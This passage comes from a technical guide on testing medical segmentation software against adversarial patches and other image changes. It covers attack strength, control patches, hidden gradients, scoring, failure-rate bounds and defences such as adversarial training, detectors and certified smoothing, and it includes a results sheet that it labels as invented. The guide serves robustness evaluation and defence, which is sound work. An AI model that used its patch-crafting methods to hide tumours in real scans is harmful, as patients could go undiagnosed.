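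Testing a patch at only a few fixed positions will probably miss the most damaging one. In *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), patches did more damage to street-scene models when placed where a model was already uncertain than when placed at the centre or at random. An evaluator could search each scan for influential positions, as Nakka and Salzmann did, while keeping the patch the required distance from the target.

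### One patch or many, with or without the parameters

A patch made for one scan usually gives the attacker the best chance of success, so it makes sense as the main test. A universal patch represents an attacker who cannot process each scan. The evaluator should run both, because the universal patch was stronger for one class in *IPatch*.

A universal patch can also have a fixed or variable position. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues trained both kinds on street photographs. With patches covering about 4% of the image, DDRNet's mean IoU was 0.59 when the patch had to work at varying positions and sizes, and 0.42 when it was always at the centre. An attacker who edits files can fix the patch's position, so a test that uses only movable patches would underestimate the damage they could do.

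A manufacturer has the model's parameters and should use them in a white-box attack, the best way to find weaknesses. An independent evaluator may have only the finished product and need to build patches on substitute models. This is closer to what most outsiders could do, but a patch's failure to transfer is only weak evidence that the product is robust. In tests by Malik and colleagues, one voxel attack lowered the Dice score of the U-Net it was built on by 44 points, but lowered other networks' scores by only 1.3. A single-step attack was weaker on the U-Net but transferred slightly better, lowering the other networks' scores by 3.4 points.

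A patch trained against several models at once is more likely to work on other models. Shekhar and colleagues found that patches trained on one street-scene model barely affected others. Aggarwal and colleagues trained one patch on both PIDNet-S and SegFormer. On models not used in training, a patch covering 1.9% of the image lowered PIDNet-M's mean IoU to 0.74, compared with 0.86 for a random patch, and BiSeNetV2's to 0.60, compared with 0.68. They also chose the position more carefully, which may explain part of the improvement. A vendor should therefore not rely on the earlier negative result to show that keeping parameters secret is enough protection. An independent evaluator who cannot obtain the parameters could ask the manufacturer to run the white-box attack under supervision.

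### Controls

A patch that isn't adversarial can still change a mask because it is large, bright or unfamiliar. In street-scene tests by Nesti and colleagues, ICNet had a mean IoU of 0.78 on clean images. A random patch covering about 9% of the image lowered it to 0.60, and a trained, movable patch lowered it to 0.38. The random patch therefore caused nearly half as large a drop as the trained one.

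Testers should run every scan through the software with the trained patch, with a random patch, with a harmless artefact and with no patch. Running the unaltered scan twice shows whether the software gives the same mask each time. The random patch should have the same size and position as the trained one. Shuffling the trained patch's voxels is a good way to make it, because this destroys the pattern but keeps the mean and spread of intensities. On MRI, a shuffled patch shifts whole-scan normalisation by the same amount as the trained patch, so any difference between their effects comes from the pattern.

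The control also needs as many tries as the trained patch. If the evaluator keeps the worst result from twelve trained patches per scan, they must keep the worst from twelve shuffled patches too. Otherwise the trained patches would look more harmful partly because more of them were tried.

Harmless artefacts include streaks from a metal implant, skin markers, tubes and the edge of the scanner table. Testing with them shows whether the software fails on things that hospital staff see in scans every week. If it does, the manufacturer has a safety problem even if nobody attacks the product.

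### What ordinary corruption does to medical models

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested MedSAM and SAM-Med2D for this kind of fragility after adapting them to each task in several ways. They built 40 types of image corruption, each with up to five levels of severity. Of these, 28 are specific to medical imaging, such as metal streaks on CT and ghosting on MRI.

The average damage was small. IoU fell by 0.025 when the developers had retrained the whole model, and by 0.048 when they had used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The average fall was smallest for brain MRI, at 0.019, and largest for bowel endoscopy, at 0.050.

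Some combinations did much worse. When SAM-Med2D outlined the optic disc, medical corruptions lowered its IoU by 0.018 after full retraining but by 0.109 after LoRA. A hospital or vendor that adapts a model should repeat the controls on the adapted version, since results for the original may not apply.

The benchmark is no basis for a pass mark on CT, because its segmentation results cover skin, bowel, brain MRI and eye images. Resistance to ordinary corruption also doesn't predict resistance to attack. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues altered parts of street photographs and scored the altered and unaltered parts separately. Across 14 models, the transformers coped better than the convolutional networks with local noise and snow, but were highly vulnerable to local attacks, which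 the convolutional networks resisted better.

### Software that depends on a user's prompt

Some products need the user to draw a box around the organ or tumour, which adds another source of variation. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people for 500 images, including medical ones. The smallest version of the original SAM had an average IoU of 83% on heart MRI, but the IoU for the same image varied between different people's boxes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Moving a box by a single pixel sometimes changed the mask considerably.

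An evaluator who draws a new box after adding the patch could easily mistake this variation for an attack. The evaluator should use the same box for the unaltered scan, the controls and the trained patch, then repeat the whole comparison with several realistic boxes. Moskalenko and colleagues also searched for boxes that a person might plausibly draw but that gave especially poor masks, a useful test even without a patch.

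An attack can still work when the prompt changes. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), one pattern spread over the whole image lowered a model's mean IoU from 78% to 4% on everyday images with text prompts. The attack also worked with point and box prompts.

### Weak attacks give false reassurance

The most common attack on a segmentation model increases its average cross-entropy, but this works poorly. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong label, so the attack wastes optimization on pixels whose labels it has already changed.

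Suppose that there are two possible labels. One pixel is already wrong, with a probability of 0.01 for its correct label, and another is still right, with a probability of 0.9. The pull of each pixel on the attack is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label:

- already wrong: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99
- still right: 1 − 0.9 = 0.10

The pixel that is already mislabelled pulls about ten times as hard as the one that is still right. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) multiply each pull by p^(1−q), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label and q is a number the attacker sets. With q = 0, the pull becomes 0.0099 for the mislabelled pixel and 0.09 for the correct one, so the correct pixel now pulls about nine times as hard. No single q worked best everywhere, so they start with q below 0 and raise it towards 1 during the attack. They chose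 this schedule using images kept separate from the final test.

The table shows the extent to which weaker tests have overstated robustness. In all three rows, developers had trained the models to resist attack, and the attacks spread faint noise across everyday or street images.

| Model and measure | Clean images | Weaker test | Stronger test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UPerNet, share of pixels labelled correctly | 93% | 45% | 28% |
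| UPerNet, mean IoU | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| DeepLabv3, IoU averaged image by image | 0.50 | 0.45 | Below 0.001 |

The UPerNet figures come from Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. Their stronger test combines several attacks and keeps the most damaging results. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) went further in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, running ten attacks on every image. They found that models trained on half clean and half attacked images had almost no robustness. Different attacks worked best on different models, so it isn't safe to test with only one.

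For now, a reasonable minimum is several attacks with different objectives, each run for about 300 steps with automatic control of the step size. Matyasko and colleagues use these settings for every attack they compare. By that standard, the 20 steps that Malik and colleagues used on medical scans may have been too few. This guidance was not written for patches in 3D scans, but patch attacks can also be stopped too early. When Nesti and colleagues made their attack concentrate on pixels the model still labelled correctly, training levelled off after about 25 passes through the images, while the ordinary version was still improving slowly after 200.

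An attack on every label at once may also fail to change the one that matters. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found that attacking a whole street scene produced much the same result as attacking the road alone, possibly because road covers so much of the picture. In a liver scan, an untargeted attack might similarly change mostly liver labels and leave a small tumour's labels intact, so the evaluator should target the tumour directly.

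They also repeated the attack, each time targeting only the pixels that earlier attempts had failed to change, and found weaknesses that a single run had missed. The combined result shows which labels some patch can change, but not that one patch can change them all. A clinical failure should therefore count only if a single patch produced the complete wrong mask.

### Hidden gradients

White-box attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each voxel would affect the output. Preprocessing can hide this effect. If the software clips CT values at a lower limit of −20, changing a voxel from −500 to −490 has no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero. The attack then leaves that voxel unchanged, even though raising it to 50 might have changed the mask.

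The evaluator can avoid this by starting the search inside the range that reaches the network, or by keeping the clipping when running the model but ignoring it when calculating the gradient. Nakka and Salzmann built each model's normalisation into the network they attacked, so their calculation accounted for it. Some later steps, such as deleting all but the largest piece of a mask, have no useful gradient. The evaluator can train the patch without such a step but must score the final mask with that step included.

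Defences can hide gradients too. If the software blurs or shifts the scan at random, the attack should average the gradient over many randomly altered versions of the scan. An attack designed around a known defence is called an adaptive attack, and a claim that a defence works means little unless the defence has been tested against one. Croce and colleagues point out that developers had tested denoising defences for segmentation only with limited attacks, and that stronger attacks had already broken similar defences for classifiers.

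Several results should make an evaluator suspect that the attack is broken:

- A larger permitted change does less damage.
- A single step does more damage than many steps.
- Random guesses do better than the gradient.
- The attack fails even when the patch may cover the tumour and take any value.

A patch that covers the tumour itself is worth testing deliberately, because it controls all of the tumour's voxels and should be able to hide the tumour. If it can't, the failure of a remote patch is not evidence that the model is robust.

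Patches with intensities that the scan file cannot store make a model look more vulnerable than it is. The evaluator should round the patch to values that the file can store, save the altered scan as DICOM, run it through the complete product and count only the failures that still occur.

### Scores that hide or exaggerate the effect

Averages can hide lost lesions, both because Dice gives small lesions little weight and because of how the evaluator calculates the average. In one of the models that Halmosi and colleagues tested, the attack reduced mean IoU from 0.72 to 0.33 when they pooled the pixels of all the images, but from 0.74 to 0.13 when they scored each image separately and then averaged. The attacks had removed small objects while large ones partly survived, and the large ones dominated the pooled score. Even an image-by-image average can hide one missing metastasis, so the evaluator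 should count every lesion and examine the worst cases.

Counting the pixels under the patch can exaggerate its effect on distant labels. A patch 119 pixels wide that changed only the labels beneath it would still change 5.4% of the labels on a 512-by-512 slice. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* corrects for this by counting correct labels only outside the patch and dividing that count by H × W − m², where H and W are the image's height and width and m is the patch's width.

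That still includes pixels right beside the patch, where Rossolini and colleagues often found most of the damage. Separate scores for labels within 20 mm of the patch, 20 to 50 mm away and more than 50 mm away would show whether the patch affects distant labels.

### What 300 scans without a failure prove

Suppose that an attack causes no failures in 300 independent scans. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

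- (1 − p)^300 = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

So the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 100. Dividing 3 by the number of scans gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

The scans have to be independent. Three hundred slices from one patient, or ten scans from each of 30 patients, don't count as 300 independent scans. With 30 patients and no failures, the bound is about 9.5%. The bound for a subgroup also depends on the number of patients in it. If 60 of the 300 patients have a tumour smaller than 15 mm, the bound for those patients is 4.9%.

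The 1% bound applies only to that attack, that version of the software and patients like those tested. Under a stronger attack, the failure rate could be as high as 100%. Testing more scans would tighten the bound for the same attack, but wouldn't show how often a stronger one would succeed. Evaluators should therefore spend part of their budget on improving the attack, using separate scans so that the final 300 remain a fair test.

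The amount of computing is manageable. With twelve attempts per scan and 300 steps per attempt, 300 scans need 1.08 million steps. At one second per step, that takes 12.5 days on one graphics card.

### A results sheet with invented figures

**All the figures in this table are invented.** They describe an imaginary product that outlines the liver and its tumours on CT. The test uses one scan from each of 300 patients, and the software found at least one tumour of 10 mm or more on every unaltered scan. Patches are 50 mm wide and at least 50 mm from the nearest tumour. Each patch made for a single scan gets twelve attempts, and so does its shuffled control. A scan fails if any attempt causes a clinical failure.

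| Test | Scans that failed | 95% upper bound | Mean liver Dice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered scan, run a second time | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 0.96 |
| Shuffled patch, all stored values | 2 of 300 | 2.1% | 0.96 |
| Simulated metal streaks | 4 of 300 | 3.0% | 0.95 |
| Trained patch beyond the calculated reach | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 0.96 |
| Trained patch, black on screen | 3 of 300 | 2.6% | 0.96 |
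| Trained patch, all stored values | 41 of 300 | 17% | 0.95 |
| One universal patch, all stored values | 9 of 300 | 5.2% | 0.95 |
| Patch built on substitute models, all stored values | 6 of 300 | 3.9% | 0.95 |

The sheet should also record the software version, the source of the scans, the attack settings and the definition of failure, so that another evaluator can repeat the test. A list of every failed scan should give the size of the affected tumour and its distance from the patch.

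In this example, the product has a serious weakness that barely shows in the Dice column. The trained patch caused 41 failures when it could use all stored values, while the shuffled patch caused 2, so the trained pattern was responsible for most of the 41. The patch trained on substitute models caused 6 failures, which is too close to 2 to rule out chance. The patch that looked black on screen caused 3, fewer than the metal streaks did. This last result is encouraging, but before relying on it the manufacturer would have to show that clipping had not hidden the gradient used to train the patch, and then test a shuffled version of it.

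## Choosing defences: hardening, detection and proven limits

The imaginary liver product in the results sheet failed on 41 of 300 scans when a patch could use every stored value. Its manufacturer has three kinds of remedy. Hardening changes the model so that a patch has less effect on it. Detection raises an alarm when something looks wrong, without changing the model. A certified defence proves, for some voxels, that no patch up to a stated size can change the label, or that none can change it without setting off an alarm. Only a certified defence covers attacks not yet invented, but it usually reduces accuracy the most or takes the most computing time. All three add to the protection that shorter inference windows and signed images provide.

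### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to harden a model. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights so that it labels the attacked scan correctly. The weights should make this quantity as small as possible:

- average over scans of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(correct labels, output for X + δ) ]

J is the same cross-entropy the attacker uses. The search for the worst δ is the slow part. If it takes ten steps, and each takes about as long as an ordinary training step, a two-day training run grows to about 22 days. The finished model runs at its usual speed.

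Medical results for adversarial training are mixed so far. It protected Balli and colleagues' CT image-quality software well against one strong attack. It helped ROG, a network by Daza and colleagues, less on small structures, and ROG was less accurate than nnU-Net on clean scans. The two networks also differ in design, so the training may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. Outside medicine, stronger attacks by Halmosi and colleagues defeated some adversarially trained models almost completely.

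These developers trained against faint noise over the whole image. Patches are harder to train against because a patch 50 pixels wide can be placed in more than 214,000 positions on a slice 512 pixels wide, and training can sample only a few of them. *IPG* (2025), a paper on object detectors, names this variety of positions as a main difficulty. A manufacturer that trains against patches should therefore test with sizes, positions and intensities not used in training.

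### Limiting attention

Another way to harden a transformer is to limit how much weight self-attention can give to any one position. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* did this in 2024 with two changes. The first squeezes the raw attention scores into a fixed range so that no position can take more than a share T of the total weight, with T set to 0.3. The second randomly drops half of the attention links during both training and use.

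The researchers attacked images of everyday scenes with a patch 150 pixels wide in one corner. They tried to replace every class with one not in the scene while keeping all the outlines. The table gives mean IoU with the correct labels on clean images (higher is better) and with the attacker's chosen labels on attacked images (lower is better).

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
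| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlocal, convolutional with global attention | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| SegFormer | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Segmenter | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| SeMask with Swin, local attention | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| UPerNet with Swin, local attention | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The changes cost almost nothing on clean images, but the attacker still got much of what they wanted. One reason is that the cap applies to each position separately, while a patch covers many. With 1,024 positions and T at 0.3, the largest possible score counts about 438 times as much as the smallest. Ten positions under a patch could then take up to 81% of the weight between them:

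- 10 × 438 / (10 × 438 + 1,014) = 0.81

In SegFormer, the cap accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Random dropping alone lowered the attacker's score only from 0.49 to 0.47. It can also produce a slightly different mask each time it is run on the same scan, which is a drawback in a medical product.

Choosing a different network protected better against the attack than hardening a transformer. In the same test, two networks without attention, FCN and one built on ConvNeXt, scored 0.07 and 0.06 under attack with no defence. Convolutional networks still do well on abdominal CT, so a developer may be able to avoid self-attention without losing accuracy. A patch could still affect distant labels through normalisation and post-processing.

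### Filtered-ViT and its two medical images

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tries to remove the patch before the model processes the image. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours, using windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. Neighbours get more weight if they are close, similar in colour or marked as important by an attention map. A transformer then classifies many partial views of the filtered image, and a vote among these classifications gives the final label.

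On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, Khanal and colleagues report 53.2% accuracy under attack with one patch covering 1% of the image, and 46.3% with four such patches. An earlier defence, Smoothed-ViT, scored 43.8% and 31.2% in the same two tests. With a single patch covering 4%, the newer defence scored only slightly higher, at 36.7% against 35.3%.

Their clean accuracy is hard to interpret because it varies with the patch setting, even though clean images contain no patches. It falls from 85.1% with one small patch to 79.8% with four and 67.5% with one large patch. The smoothing settings may have changed with the expected patch, but the paper does not explain the drop.

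The medical test of Filtered-ViT involves no attacker and no segmentation, and it uses only two images. In a chest X-ray, an ordinary transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. In a brain MRI, the ordinary model mistook a dark artefact for small bleeds in 85% of cases, compared with 58% for Filtered-ViT. Two images can only illustrate the defence's effect, and the 58% error rate on the MRI is still very high.

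A median filter can also erase small lesions. If a lesion fills four of the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 window, an ordinary median takes its value from the healthy majority. The extra weights in Filtered-ViT should reduce this effect, but a developer would have to measure how many small lesions survive. A patch 50 pixels wide is much larger than a 7-pixel window, so its broad light and dark areas could pass through the filter. Even against fine grain, simple blurring recovered only part of the lost accuracy in the thyroid study by Dietrich and McShannon.

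### Comparing internal features with those of each class

A remote patch leaves the target's pixels unchanged, but it must change the network's internal features there to change the label. Nakka and Salzmann built a detector on this idea. They used training images to calculate the average features of each class at every layer, and how much those features normally vary. For a new image, the detector measures how far the features at each position lie from the nearest class average, in units of the normal variation (the Mahalanobis distance).

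Suppose that one feature averages 2.0 for liver and 4.0 for tumour, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The detector's score is minus the squared distance to the nearer class:

- ordinary liver voxel at 2.3: −(0.3 / 0.5)² = −0.36
- tumour voxel that a patch has pushed to 3.0: −(1.0 / 0.5)² = −4

The second voxel resembles neither class, so it looks suspicious. Nakka and Salzmann trained a simple classifier on examples of fooled and normal pixels to combine the scores from all the layers.

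They compared this detector with two older ones. The first labels 50 random crops of the image and checks whether the labels agree where crops overlap. The second redraws the image from its label map and compares the result with the original. The table shows each detector's area under the ROC curve for the street-scene attack that altered only the most influential background blocks. This area is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

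| Network | Agreement between crops | Redrawn image | Internal features, whole image | Internal features, single pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCN | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| PSPNet | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PSANet | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DANet | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Checking crops worked well when noise covered the whole image, with scores of 0.89 to 1.00, but it barely beat guessing when the attack was local. The three whole-image scores for PSPNet are identical to those for a different attack in the same results, which may be a copying error, but the pattern is clear without them. nnU-Net already labels most voxels in several overlapping windows, so this result is a warning for medical software developers who might hope to detect patches by comparing those labels instead of just averaging them.

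The attacks in this comparison tried to fool only the segmentation. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a loss term that pushes the tumour's features all the way to 2.0, where they would look like ordinary liver. This is harder for a distant patch, and how much harder is worth measuring before anyone relies on the detector.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of attacks, wrongly flags 5% of clean scans, and one scan in 10,000 has been attacked. Among 100,000 scans:

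- attacked scans flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- clean scans flagged: 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000

Staff would investigate more than 500 clean scans for each attack they found.

In *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020) tested a detector on brain MRI. They trained a U-Net to reproduce the frequency spectrum of clean slices, and rejected any slice whose spectrum it reproduced badly. The detector's average area under the curve was 0.98 for attacks on three segmentation networks, compared with 0.91 when it used the ordinary image.

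The score dropped to 0.53 when Park and colleagues left the spectrum in its original layout instead of moving the low frequencies to the centre, although moving them adds no information. A detector that depends so heavily on layout needs careful testing on each new scanner and type of scan. They also used attacks that can alter the whole slice, which may leave more traces in the spectrum than a small patch would.

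### Automatic checks of the mask

Software can also check whether the anatomy in the finished mask is plausible, whether a second model agrees, and how certain the first model was.

Plausibility rules take little effort to add. For example, a liver has a normal range of volumes, lies on a particular side of the body and usually forms one piece. Such rules would catch the heart outlined as a playing-card symbol in the attack by Bortsova and colleagues, and might catch many of the false islands that Poel and colleagues found in brain-tumour masks. They would not catch a false mask copied from another patient, as in the attack by Ozbulak and colleagues. They also can't catch a missing tumour, because a liver without a tumour is plausible. Comparing the mask with the patient's previous scan is a better check for missing tumours, since a lesion that was 20 mm across last month should not have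 vanished without treatment.

Comparing a model's output with a second model's helps only if the patch does not fool both. This check would have exposed the voxel attack of Malik and colleagues, which barely affected networks other than the one it was built on. But their frequency attack transferred between networks trained on the same scans, and two models that are both wrong might well agree. The second model should therefore have different training data and a different design, and preferably a shorter reach, so that a patch in the margin cannot affect it. An attacker with both models can still train one patch against the pair, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with two street-scene networks.

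The third check uses the model's own probabilities. If a voxel has a probability of 0.55 for liver and 0.45 for tumour, the software can mark it as uncertain. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses this idea to detect attacks. The check should work best against a weak attack that only just changes the label. A stronger attack can continue until the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, and ordinary cross-entropy attacks tend to do this anyway, so low uncertainty is poor evidence that a mask is right.

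These checks are still worth having because they also find ordinary mistakes and because an attack has to pass all of them at once. But none of them limits what an unknown attack could do.

### Demasked Smoothing, step by step

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, describe what they believe is the first certified defence against patches for segmentation. They call it Demasked Smoothing. If the software hides the patch, the patch can have no effect. Nobody knows where the patch is, so the software hides each part of the image in turn:

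1. Make several copies of the image and hide a different strip in each, so that at least one strip completely covers any patch of the expected size.
2. Fill in each hidden strip with a separate inpainting model, which guesses the missing content from the rest of the image.
3. Segment the original and every filled-in copy with the ordinary model.
4. Compare the labels at each pixel, and raise an alert wherever they differ.

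In this example, the image is 10 columns wide and the patch is up to 2 columns wide. Strips 4 columns wide, each starting 3 columns after the last, cover all nine possible patch positions. The table follows one liver pixel in column 9. The attacker puts a patch in columns 2 and 3 to make the model label that pixel as tumour.

| Copy | Hidden columns | Label, clean image | Label, patched image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
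| Original | None | Liver | Tumour |
| 1 | 1–4 | Liver | Liver |
| 2 | 4–7 | Liver | Tumour |
| 3 | 7–10 | Liver | Tumour |

Copy 1 hides the whole patch, so it is identical for the clean and patched images and must get the same label. On the clean image, that label matched the original's. If the patch changes the original's label, the two no longer match and the software raises an alert. This holds for any segmentation model and any pattern in the patch. A pixel is certified if all the clean copies agree on its label.

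This is certified detection, which gives the user the model's normal mask with alerts added. Certified recovery offers a stronger guarantee, that the label itself stays the same. The software cuts the image into blocks as wide as the patch and makes five copies, each showing only every fifth block. For a patch two columns wide in an image 20 columns wide, the first copy shows columns 1–2 and 11–12, the second shows 3–4 and 13–14, and so on. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring blocks, so it can affect at most two copies. The model labels each pixel in all five copies, and the software keeps the majority label. If all five labels agreed on the clean image, at least three remain the same after an attack, so the majority label does not change.

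The drawback is that each copy shows only a fifth of the image, and the inpainting model has to fill in the rest by estimation. The table gives the results for BEiT-B, a transformer, on everyday scenes. The certified share includes only certified pixels whose labels are also correct.

| Promise | Patch, share of image | Certified pixels | Mean IoU of the mask the user gets | False alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
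| Detection | 1% | 63.6% | 0.53, same as undefended | 20% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 46.2% | 0.25 | None |
| Recovery, image may already contain a patch | 0.1% | 42.0% | 0.20 | None |

On a second dataset, with a convolutional network, the certified share was 47.1% for detection and 29.5% for recovery. When Yatsura and colleagues varied the patch size on 200 images, detection results stayed high for patches covering up to 5% of the image, while recovery results declined slowly up to 2%. On a CT slice 512 pixels wide with 0.8 mm pixels, a 1% patch is about 41 mm wide and a 5% patch about 92 mm.

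Certified recovery halved the model's accuracy on clean images, and at that accuracy it is of no use to a hospital. Detection is more promising, but on unattacked images its alerts covered a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels.

A certificate normally describes a clean image, but any hospital has only the scan as received, which may already contain a patch (last row of the table). Yatsura and colleagues show that recovery can still give a guarantee in this case. They estimate how often it would by allowing for two patches instead of one, which requires at least nine copies. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the same problem for classifiers.

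Detection gives a weaker assurance on a received scan. If no alert appears at a voxel, its label matches the one the model gives with the patch hidden. That label might still differ from the clean scan's label if the strip covering the patch also hid something important, such as the tumour.

### What filling in does to a small lesion

Certification was much less successful for small objects than for large ones. For detection, the certified share of a class averaged 57% for large classes such as roads and buildings, but 33% over all classes. Yatsura and colleagues consider this gap unavoidable because a patch could completely cover a small object.

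When a strip hides the whole of a small liver tumour, the inpainting model will most likely fill the gap with healthy liver, since nothing outside the strip indicates a tumour. The segmentation of that copy then differs from that of the original, and the software raises an alert on a clean scan. Every small tumour would trigger such an alert, so staff could not tell an attack from an ordinary lesion. If the inpainting model added tumours that were not there, it would cause false alerts elsewhere.

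A remote patch, however, does not cover the tumour, so for each voxel the software could ignore the copies that hide that voxel or its immediate surroundings and compare only the others. Suppose the pixel in column 9 is now a tumour, and the patch in columns 2 and 3 makes the model label that pixel as liver.

| Copy | Hidden columns | Label, clean image | Label, patched image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
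| Original | None | Tumour | Liver |
| 1 | 1–4 | Tumour | Tumour |
| 2 | 4–7 | Tumour | Liver |
| 3, ignored | 7–10 | Liver | Liver |

Without copy 3, the clean image causes no alert, but the patched image still does. The original proof still holds for any patch that one of the remaining copies completely hides. A patch directly above the tumour is in the same columns as the tumour, so the software would also need copies with hidden rows. The modification no longer protects against a patch on or beside the tumour.

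This variation is not part of the published method. Its value depends on the share of tumours that keep their label in every copy that leaves them visible, which a manufacturer could measure on clean scans. A remote patch of the stated size could not remove those tumours from the mask without an alert, provided it is far enough away for a strip to hide it without touching the tumour.

### From photographs to 3D scans

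Searches of arXiv found no version of Demasked Smoothing for medical scans. More recent masking defences, including *CertMask* (2025), are for classifiers. The proof extends to 3D if slabs replace strips, since a thick enough slab hides the whole patch.

Suppose that a scan covers 410 by 410 by 432 mm with voxels 1.5 mm apart, or about 273 by 273 by 288 voxels, and that the patch is up to 34 voxels (51 mm) wide. With slabs 68 voxels thick, a new one can start every 68 − 34 + 1 = 35 voxels. That takes 7 slabs across the body, 7 from front to back and 8 along it:

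- copies to segment: 7 + 7 + 8 = 22, plus the original
- time at 30 seconds each: 23 × 30 s = 11.5 minutes, plus the time for filling in

The basic method needs slabs in only one direction. The modified version needs slabs in all three, because a patch may be separated from the tumour along only one axis. With these slabs, the modified version would cover every tumour that is more than 34 voxels (51 mm) from the patch along at least one axis. Thinner slabs would shorten that distance but require more copies. Hiding boxes instead of slabs would leave more of each scan visible but require 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 copies.

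Each slab hides about a quarter of the scan, which the software has to fill in convincingly. When Yatsura and colleagues left the hidden strips black instead of inpainting them, the share of pixels certified for detection fell from 63% to 21%. Their inpainting model was trained on photographs, so a medical version would need one trained on scans. In 2019, CT-GAN could fill a small cube of lung with believable healthy tissue, but filling a slab through the whole abdomen is much harder. Poor inpainting does not weaken the proof, but it reduces the number of certified voxels and adds false alerts.

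A patch that fills a given share of the image is also wider, relative to the image, in 3D than in 2D. A square covering 1% of a slice is 10% as wide as the slice, but a cube filling 1% of a cubic scan is 21.5% as wide as the scan, so the slabs have to be correspondingly thicker.

The developer must hide the slab in the scan as received, before normalisation and cropping. Otherwise the patch could still shift the scan's mean or the position of the windows, and so influence every copy. The software must also always give the same output for the same input, which rules out randomly dropping attention links unless the developer fixes the random choices.

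The original experiments took about two hours to process 2,000 images on five V100 graphics cards, or 18 card-seconds per image. At that rate, a CT with 150 separately processed slices would take 45 minutes on one card, though newer cards are faster. Such a delay could be acceptable in radiotherapy planning but not in stroke care.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, unlike Demasked Smoothing, has been tried on medical segmentation. The software adds random noise to an image many times, segments every noisy copy, and gives each pixel its most common label. If one label is common enough, a small change to the image cannot overturn the result. The certified radius is:

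- R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the label's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share to a number of standard deviations. If the software labels a pixel only when p is at least 0.75, R is 0.67σ. The certificate covers every change whose total size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is at most R.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) introduced randomized smoothing for segmentation and certified up to 88% of pixels on Cityscapes. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by certifying a broader category where it cannot certify the exact class. This would be little help with a tumour, because the broader category might be "liver or tumour".

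In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to medical images. They clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, before segmenting it, so the segmentation network needs no retraining. The table gives certified Dice scores for one network, ResUNet++.

| Noise σ | Radius R | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones | Skin lesions |
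| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Without noise, the same network scored 0.97 for lungs, 0.94 for the heart and 0.93 for collarbones. Scores fell most for the thin collarbones, because cleaning up the noise also removes fine detail, and they would probably fall for small tumours too. The drop also depends on the network. On one collection of lung X-rays, DeepLabV2's score fell from 0.80 at the lowest noise level to 0.04 at the highest, while U-Net's fell only from 0.95 to 0.89.

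These certificates say very little about patches. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a patch 50 pixels wide changes all its 2,500 pixels by the same amount d. Its total size is √2,500 × d = 50d. Even the largest radius in the table then allows only:

- d = 0.67 / 50 = 0.013, or about 3 brightness steps out of 255

A vendor could truthfully claim certified robustness for a model that has no protection against a visible patch, because a patch can change its pixels by far more than the certified limit.

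### Formal and probabilistic verification

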